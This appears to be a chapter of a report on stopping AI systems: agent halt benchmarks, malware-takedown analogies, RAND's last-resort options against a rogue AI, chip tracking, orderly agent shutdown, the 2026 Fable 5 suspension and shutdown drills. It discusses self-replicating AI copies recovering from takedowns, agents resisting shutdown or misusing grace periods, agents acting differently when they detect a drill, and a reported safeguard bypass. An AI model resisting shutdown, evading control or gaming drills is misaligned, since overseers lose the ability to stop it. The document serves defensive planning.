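The messages stopped harmless agents too. Without a message, an agent using GPT-5.2 completed 79% of 250 legitimate tasks. It completed 22% with the selected text and less than 1% with the direct command. Lee and colleagues suggest placing the text only on sensitive pages, such as payment forms, to limit this damage.

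Even a successful halt ends only one task. The weights stay on the attacker's machine, and the attacker can restart the agent a minute later. The benchmark also runs each test only once, and it covers only agents that browse the web, so it gives no evidence about a copy that is writing code or attacking a network.

### Three malware takedowns

Police and security researchers have long experience of stopping unwanted software on machines they don't own. GameOver Zeus and Emotet were botnets, networks of infected computers under a criminal's control. WannaCry was a worm, a program that spreads by itself, and it locked victims' files for ransom.

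| Case | What defenders seized or sent | Machines involved | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| GameOver Zeus, 2014 | Redirected infected machines to a substitute server under court orders | An estimated 500,000 to 1 million | A new version within about six weeks |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Registered a web address that the worm checked before it ran | More than 200,000 in about 150 countries | Altered versions within days |
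| Emotet, 2021 | Seized several hundred servers and sent out a file that removed the program | More than 1.6 million over about ten months | The botnet itself, after ten months |

The GameOver Zeus botnet had no central server to seize, because infected machines passed instructions to one another. The FBI and its partners broke those links and redirected the machines to a substitute server. In July 2014 the US Justice Department told a court that nearly all the active machines contacted only that server. Yet the number of infected machines had fallen by just 31%, because owners still had to clean their own computers. The department charged the alleged leader, Evgeniy Bogachev, but never arrested him.

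Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, stopped the WannaCry worm partly by luck. He registered an unused address he had found in its code, and new infections turned out to shut themselves down if the address replied. Machines whose files were already locked stayed locked, and networks that blocked connections to the address got no protection. In August 2018 a WannaCry variant halted production at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Microsoft had fixed the underlying flaw two months before the original outbreak, so anyone who had installed the update was safe from the start.

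The Emotet operation went furthest, because police used the botnet's own update channel to send infected machines a file that removed Emotet on 25 April 2021. The file left behind any other malware that Emotet had installed. That November, criminals began to rebuild the network through machines infected by another botnet, TrickBot. By March 2022, researchers at the network company Lumen had counted about 130,000 newly infected machines.

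### Where the comparison with AI fails

The comparison works well for an agent that calls a hosted model. The model's provider has the same role as the seized server and can refuse the agent's requests wherever the agent's harness runs.

Seizing servers and sending out a removal file, as police did against the Emotet malware, works badly against an AI copy that has its own weights, because the copy needs no outside instructions. There may be no server to seize, no address that the copy checks and no update channel that could deliver the file. A single removal file worked on Emotet because police knew how the program installed itself. An AI agent might install each copy differently, so a tool that removes one copy could miss the next.

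A capable AI model is harder to hide than Emotet, which could run unnoticed on an office computer. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 gigabytes and needs an expensive chip. The owner of a hijacked AI server is likely to notice that somebody else is using it. This advantage for defenders shrinks as smaller models improve. Gulf News reports that Anthropic got a nine-billion-parameter model to run on eight of nine kinds of hardware. Playtech reports that Anthropic also spread one model across 15 television boxes, where it ran slowly.

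Criminals had to rebuild Emotet, but AI copies that can replicate could recover without anyone's help. Anthropic thinks such systems might take days to double in number. If the doubling time were three days and a takedown removed 98% of copies, the rest would be back to the original number in about 17 days:

3 × log₂(1 / 0.02) ≈ 17

Defenders who remove copies continuously would have to eliminate more than 21% of them every day to make the total fall. Repairing the flaws that copies use to spread, or closing the accounts used to pay for their servers, would lengthen the doubling time.

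### RAND's three last resorts

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper from the research organization RAND, Vermeer (2025) considers what the United States could do if all this failed. He assumes that an AI system has spread or will spread around the world, threatens humanity or the survival of the US government, and can function without human maintenance. He looks only at measures that might work worldwide and that one country could take quickly by itself.

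**Electromagnetic pulse.** A nuclear weapon detonated high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse that can destroy electronics. Vermeer estimates that one detonation creates a strong enough field over about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take about 150 detonations. The effect on electronics is very uncertain, because buildings weaken the pulse. Metal siding alone can reduce it tenfold, and large data centres may be especially well shielded. The power grid is more exposed, so an attack could cripple hospitals and water supplies and leave the AI's chips intact. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the detonations for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the option may not be viable, and that cutting power to specific targets would probably be better where those targets are known.

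**Global internet shutdown.** This would aim to keep copies from spreading and coordinating. Vermeer considers three approaches:

- Stopping the exchange of routes between networks would require control of nearly all the largest backbone providers, most of which are probably outside the United States.
- Disabling the system that translates web addresses into numerical ones looks more tractable. Twelve organizations run its root servers, and nine have their headquarters in the United States. But stored records would keep many addresses working for about a day, and a capable AI might not need the system at all.
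- Physically disconnecting the internet would involve more than 1,000 exchange points and about 600 undersea cables. Vermeer calls a complete disconnection impossible in any useful time, though disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic.

All three would disrupt banking, public safety and other essential services. They would also leave every existing copy running, and people would have to hunt for those copies without the internet. Vermeer thinks a complete shutdown is unlikely to succeed, and that even a successful one would only contain the AI.

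**Specialized AI tools.** Vermeer describes two kinds of AI tool that could be used against a rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would spread across computers and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer AI" would find its copies and delete them. Neither tool exists, and both would have to break into machines and adapt as the rogue AI fought back. A tool capable of that might itself escape control. Restricting the hunter/killer AI would make it safer but perhaps too weak to defeat the rogue AI. It might compensate by running on whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to scavenge for computing power. Vermeer thinks these tools would do less damage to infrastructure than the other options and are relatively more likely to work, but he stresses that they are speculative.

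He concludes that existing technical tools may offer no effective solution, that countries should plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that prevention is therefore essential. His pessimism applies to the extreme case he chose. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, and most of the incidents described so far would call for those.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier RAND exercise, run in four sessions, in which participants played senior US officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants chose incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI agent. Many thought current capabilities would be insufficient, and they wanted a detailed response plan written in advance.

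### Tracking chips and limiting the spread of weights

Barnett and colleagues propose preparations that would make the extreme case less likely. Governments would record where advanced AI chips are so that they could inspect the chips or shut them down. Developers would protect their models' weights from theft, and governments would restrict the public release of the most dangerous models. The researchers think that an AI system confined to data centres would be relatively easy to shut down once authorities had located it.

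They see no technological obstacle to tracking chip shipments or limiting open release, so both could start soon. They give a medium rating to protecting weights and to concentrating chips in a few registered data centres, both of which need significant work. They give the lowest rating to tracking chips through built-in hardware, models that run only on particular hardware, and models that nobody can retrain for dangerous uses.

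A register of chips would help most after someone had traced a copy to a data centre, because it would show who owned the hardware and what else was there. It wouldn't show which chips were running the copy, and it would miss smuggled chips and those sold before tracking began. As with chip licences, the older chips would become a smaller share of the total over time, but they could still run a model like Qwen3.6-27B.

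Limits on open release face a stronger objection. Published weights let outside researchers examine a model and let customers run it without depending on a few large companies. Barnett and colleagues themselves list extreme concentration of power among the dangers of AI, which restricting publication could worsen. Limits also come too late for models already public. In the Palisade tests, a downloadable model did as well as GPT-5.4 when refusals were excluded, so the extra danger of the next model would have to justify a limit on new releases.

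Chip tracking and release limits also require cooperation from many governments, and a country that refused could host copies that others had banned. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their measures would greatly expand international authority over AI. Their longer list includes monitoring AI researchers' computers and tracking key researchers' locations and employers. They argue that waiting until dangerous systems have spread would require much more intrusive measures, and might not work at all. That argument is strongest for data-centre chips, which are expensive and relatively few. It is weaker for personal computers and household devices, where monitoring would affect far more people and Barnett and colleagues rate the technology as least ready.

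## Limiting the damage of a shutdown and practising it

A shutdown can leave work half done and harm people who depend on the system. Operators can limit both kinds of damage by planning how each agent stops and who takes over its work, and then practising the plan.

### When to let work finish

In an orderly stop, the operator refuses new tasks immediately, gives each agent a short grace period to complete its current step, and then ends whatever is still running. Whether to allow the grace period depends on what the agent could do in that time and how hard it would be to clean up a half-finished step.

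The wholesaler's faulty purchasing agent wastes $50,000 an hour, or about $14 a second. If sorting out its unfinished orders would cost $600 in staff time, letting it finish them is cheaper as long as that takes less than 43 seconds (600 / 14).

This calculation applies only if the step is harmless. If the agent is copying stolen passwords, staff should cut it off at once. An agent that resists shutdown may also misuse the grace period, so something outside the agent has to enforce the deadline.

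Often the agent doesn't have to finish the step itself. If its software recorded the step in advance, a small conventional program can complete or undo it after the agent has stopped.

Sometimes the safe state requires equipment to keep running. Suppose the wholesaler's agent also controls the refrigeration in a cold store. If the agent stops while the compressors are off, the food could spoil overnight. In the safe state, an ordinary thermostat holds the room at 3 °C. It has to take over without a message from the agent.

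### An agent halted between two payments

Say the purchasing agent is buying a container of fruit. It has to pay the grower $30,000 and a shipping company $5,000, and the shipping company will cancel the booking if it isn't paid by 17:00. At 14:00:00 the agent sends the payment to the grower. Two seconds later staff stop the agent, before the bank has replied and before the agent has paid the shipping company.

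The agent's log contains one payment sent and no confirmation, so staff have to ask the bank what happened to it.

| Grower's payment at the bank | Can the wholesaler reverse it? | What staff can do |
|---|---|---|
| Never arrived | There is nothing to reverse | Make both payments or neither |
| Pending | Yes, until the bank releases it at 18:00 | Cancel it, or leave it and pay the shipping company |
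| Completed | Only if the grower agrees to a refund | Usually pay the shipping company, so that the fruit at least arrives |

The Gulf News opinion article *Payments, customer records and connected services need controls that work in practice* uses a similar hypothetical payment. It points out that technical staff may know how to disconnect a system, while business and risk staff know what the interruption could affect. Before anyone at the wholesaler approves a restart, someone in accounts should confirm the payment's status with the bank, and a human buyer should decide whether the company wants the fruit, since a faulty agent placed the order.

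Otherwise the restarted agent may find no confirmation in its log and pay the grower a second time. To prevent this, the agent's software can save a unique reference number before it sends each payment, and reuse that number if it retries. The bank, or the wholesaler's own payment gateway, must then refuse a second payment with the same number.

The order of the payments matters too. If the shipping company refunds cancelled bookings and the grower refunds nothing, the agent should pay the shipping company first. If the agent is then stopped between the payments, the wholesaler will have spent $5,000 that it can recover instead of $30,000 that it can't. More generally, a chain of actions is safest to interrupt if as many steps as possible can be undone by another action and the irreversible steps come last.

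### When only part of a group stops

A group of agents can become more dangerous when most of them stop. ARCHES, a 2020 research agenda, compares this to a pilot taking off during an air traffic controllers' strike. It supports the claim by argument, not with a measured case.

Suppose the wholesaler divides its purchasing among three agents. A buyer places 25 orders an hour, worth $2,000 each on average. A checker rejects the one order in ten that is wrong, and a payer pays for the rest. If a stop order reaches only the checker, and the payer pays for any order that hasn't been rejected, the wholesaler starts paying for the wrong orders too, at $5,000 an hour.

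An operator should assume that if an agent is still running after a stop order, the agents it works with have stopped. For example, one agent might make payments and another check them. If the order misses each agent independently 1% of the time, a paying agent that it misses has a 99% chance of running without its checker. If the order misses each agent half the time, that chance is 50%. The more reliable order is still better, because it leaves the paying agent running far less often.

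Staff should therefore stop each agent before the agents that keep it safe. The payer goes first, then the buyer, then the checker. If two agents check each other, staff should cut off both agents' access to outside services before stopping either. Stopping agents in sequence takes longer. With 60-second leases, each of the three may take up to 63 seconds to stop, so the whole group may take up to 189 seconds.

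That may be too slow in an emergency, so each agent should also be safe when the others stop. The payer could require a signed approval from the checker for every order, no more than a minute old. Payments would then end within about a minute of the checker stopping, even if it had only crashed, and staff could stop all three agents at once. The payer must not be able to approve orders itself when the checker is missing, though some software might allow this to keep work moving.

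### The suspension of Fable 5

Customers who build their software on a hosted model can lose access to that model without warning, as happened in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive security work. On 12 June the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could use either model.

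Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that he relied on a 2018 law on emerging technologies and a regulation on foreign military intelligence. The department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, and it had said in earlier opinions that remote access to software was not an export. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that the order had no interagency review and needed none.

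The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models could find the same flaws. If so, the bypass added little danger and this was a false stop, but Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion. Mayer Brown thinks the two models' reported offensive capabilities gave the government some factual basis for concern.

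Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. Another law firm's guide, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises companies to consider whether they need controls to establish the nationality of AI users. Such controls might have let Anthropic keep serving Americans.

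A notice of the suspension appeared at 00:50 UTC, about three and a half hours after the order arrived, according to the outage tracker IsDown (2026). Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) records a notice from Amazon's cloud at 01:26 UTC saying that Anthropic had asked Amazon to revoke access in all regions. Amazon's notice shows that Anthropic depended on another company to cut off some of its customers, though neither notice establishes when access ended. The State of AI, a news site, reports that running sessions ended in errors and new requests went to a weaker model, but Anthropic's announcements mention neither.

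Birchall (2026), in *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’*, reports that Anthropic has more than 300,000 business customers, though it is not known how many were using Fable 5. One of them, Legion, a US legal software company that employs developers in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026), Legion said it had "lost the latest tool at the centre of its development instantaneously" and called the harm irreparable and existential. These are a plaintiff's claims, and Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so Legion could presumably have gone back to the model it had used a week earlier. A company that had relied on a model for a year might find it much harder to switch.

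Service returned in stages. On 26 June the government let some US organizations that protect critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, ending what Cybersecurity News calls an 18-day standoff (*U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 was back on Anthropic's own products on 1 July, with access through other companies' clouds to follow.

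Before restoring the service, Anthropic added a filter that blocks the reported bypass in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Customers who had tested their software with the original Fable 5 would therefore have needed to test it again.

### An earlier model, another supplier or manual work

An earlier model from the same supplier is usually the easiest fallback, but it may fail at the same time as the main model. On 16 June, during the suspension, all of Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models had errors at once and about 10% of requests failed, according to Pulsetic (2026), which copies status notices. The Next Web's *Claude’s latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026) reports another fault across several Claude models on 23 June. Extra traffic from Fable 5's former users might have contributed,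 but nothing in the notices confirms this. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) also records a similar fault on 6 June, before Fable 5 was released.

A shared supplier can remove most of the benefit of a fallback. Suppose a main model and its fallback are each unavailable 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down for about 53 minutes a year (0.01 × 0.01 × 8,760 hours). If half the main model's failures also take down the fallback, both are down for about 44 hours a year.

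Using a second supplier reduces this risk, but both companies may be subject to the same government. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) summarizes a white paper on this problem by Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski, which was published in August 2026 and has not been peer reviewed. They argue that the Fable 5 suspension showed Britain could lose AI systems that help protect its critical infrastructure. Downloadable Chinese models are one alternative, but the United States has reportedly considered restricting their use at home. If it asked its allies to do the same, Britain's main supply and its fallback could both depend on US decisions.

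Woodward and Rogoyski think Britain can't match American and Chinese spending on AI. They recommend running frontier models on local machines to guard against a "foreign kill switch". They also want the government to list loss of access on its risk registers and negotiate guarantees with other governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. They warn the United States that unexplained restrictions lead other countries to build their own systems, as Europe built the Galileo satellites when it feared losing access to GPS.

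Running a model locally protects a country from a wrongful withdrawal but also makes a justified one harder to enforce. If the American developer keeps the key that decrypts the weights, the US government can still order the developer to withhold it. If the British host keeps the key, the developer can't stop the model even after finding a dangerous fault, so the host needs its own people and controls for stopping it.

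Manual work doesn't depend on any AI supplier, but few companies have enough staff for it. Suppose the wholesaler has 300 orders a day and each takes eight minutes by hand. That is 40 hours of work, or a full day for five people. If only two people are trained, they can place 120 orders a day, and the backlog reaches 3,240 after 18 days. The wholesaler should decide in advance which orders come first, such as food that spoils, and have staff practise placing them.

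A fallback can also undo a safety stop, for example when a harness switches to another model and continues the stopped tasks. A person should decide which tasks are safe to resume before the fallback takes over. An earlier model from the same family may share the fault that caused the shutdown.

Darren Guccione of the password software company Keeper Security told ITPro that smaller companies are likely to depend on the same few frontier models. He advises businesses to list the processes that use each model and the systems connected to it. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers reserve in their contracts the right to restrict a model, and arrange fallbacks with customers. The AI Kill Switch Act would require officials only to consider how a shutdown would affect critical infrastructure, such as hospitals or power companies.

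### Running a drill

ITPro reports that 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals surveyed by Kiteworks, a software company, said their organizations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. Kiteworks had forecast 60%.

A partial drill stops one instance, credential or service. It is cheap enough to repeat every week, but it can't reveal faults that appear only at full scale, such as a key service that fails when thousands of machines restart together. In a full drill, the business stops everything the plan covers and runs on its fallback for a few hours, then the real keyholders restart the system. If each full drill costs the wholesaler as much as the false stop in the earlier example, monthly full drills would cost $240,000 a year. Two full drills a year, with weekly partial drills, would be more affordable.

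| What to measure | How to measure it | A mistake that makes the result look better |
|---|---|---|
| Time to last stop | From the order until the last program ends, confirmed by power meters or network records | Reporting the average |
| Share missed | Start harmless programs that are not on the inventory, and count everything still running afterwards | Counting only listed machines |
| Restarts within a set period | Watch for at least as long as the longest timer, such as 31 days for a monthly job | Ending the watch the same evening |
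| Unfinished actions | Compare the agent's log with records at banks and other services | Relying on the agent's log |

An average shutdown time can hide the slowest machines. If 9,990 machines stop in one second and ten take a minute, the average is 1.06 seconds, but a dangerous agent on one of those ten would have a minute to act.

### What a run of clean drills proves

If a shutdown fails with probability p, the chance of n independent drills without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still consistent with a clean record at 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05:

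(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Drills, none failed | The failure rate could still be | Time needed at one drill a month |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 10 months |
| 30 | 9.5% | 2.5 years |
| 100 | 3.0% | 8 years |
| 300 | 1.0% | 25 years |

The second column is an upper limit on the failure rate, and the true rate may be much lower. For 30 drills or more, 3 / n is a good approximation of this limit. One failure in 30 drills raises the limit from 9.5% to about 15%.

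A drill that stops 10,000 nodes counts as one drill, because a single fault, such as an expired signing key, could affect every node. Changing a password between drills may matter little, but after the operator replaces its orchestrator, earlier results are weak evidence about the new system. At one drill a month, few operators will reach 300 drills before they have rebuilt most of the system.

Drills in calm conditions also make a shutdown look more reliable than it is. Staff schedule them for a quiet weekday, when the keyholders are available and the network works. Real orders often come at worse times. OpenAI's second alarm in July 2026 came on a Sunday at 12:03 UTC, just after five in the morning at the company's San Francisco headquarters. The Fable 5 order reached Anthropic late on a Friday afternoon.

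A single fault can both trigger an emergency and disable the shutdown needed to stop it. Suppose a shutdown fails 1% of the time in calm conditions and 20% of the time during a network outage. If half of all emergencies happen during an outage, the shutdown fails in 10.5% of emergencies (0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 20%). Three hundred drills in calm conditions could all succeed without revealing this higher failure rate.

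Some drills should take place at night or at weekends without warning, with one keyholder absent and part of the network switched off. Staff also need to agree on a condition for ending the drill, in case it starts to harm customers. The AI agents may behave better if they recognize a drill, so some runs should include a program built to ignore the stop order. An outside observer can choose the faults and keep them secret from the responders. California may move toward independent checks of emergency shutoffs, since its governor has asked experts to recommend them.
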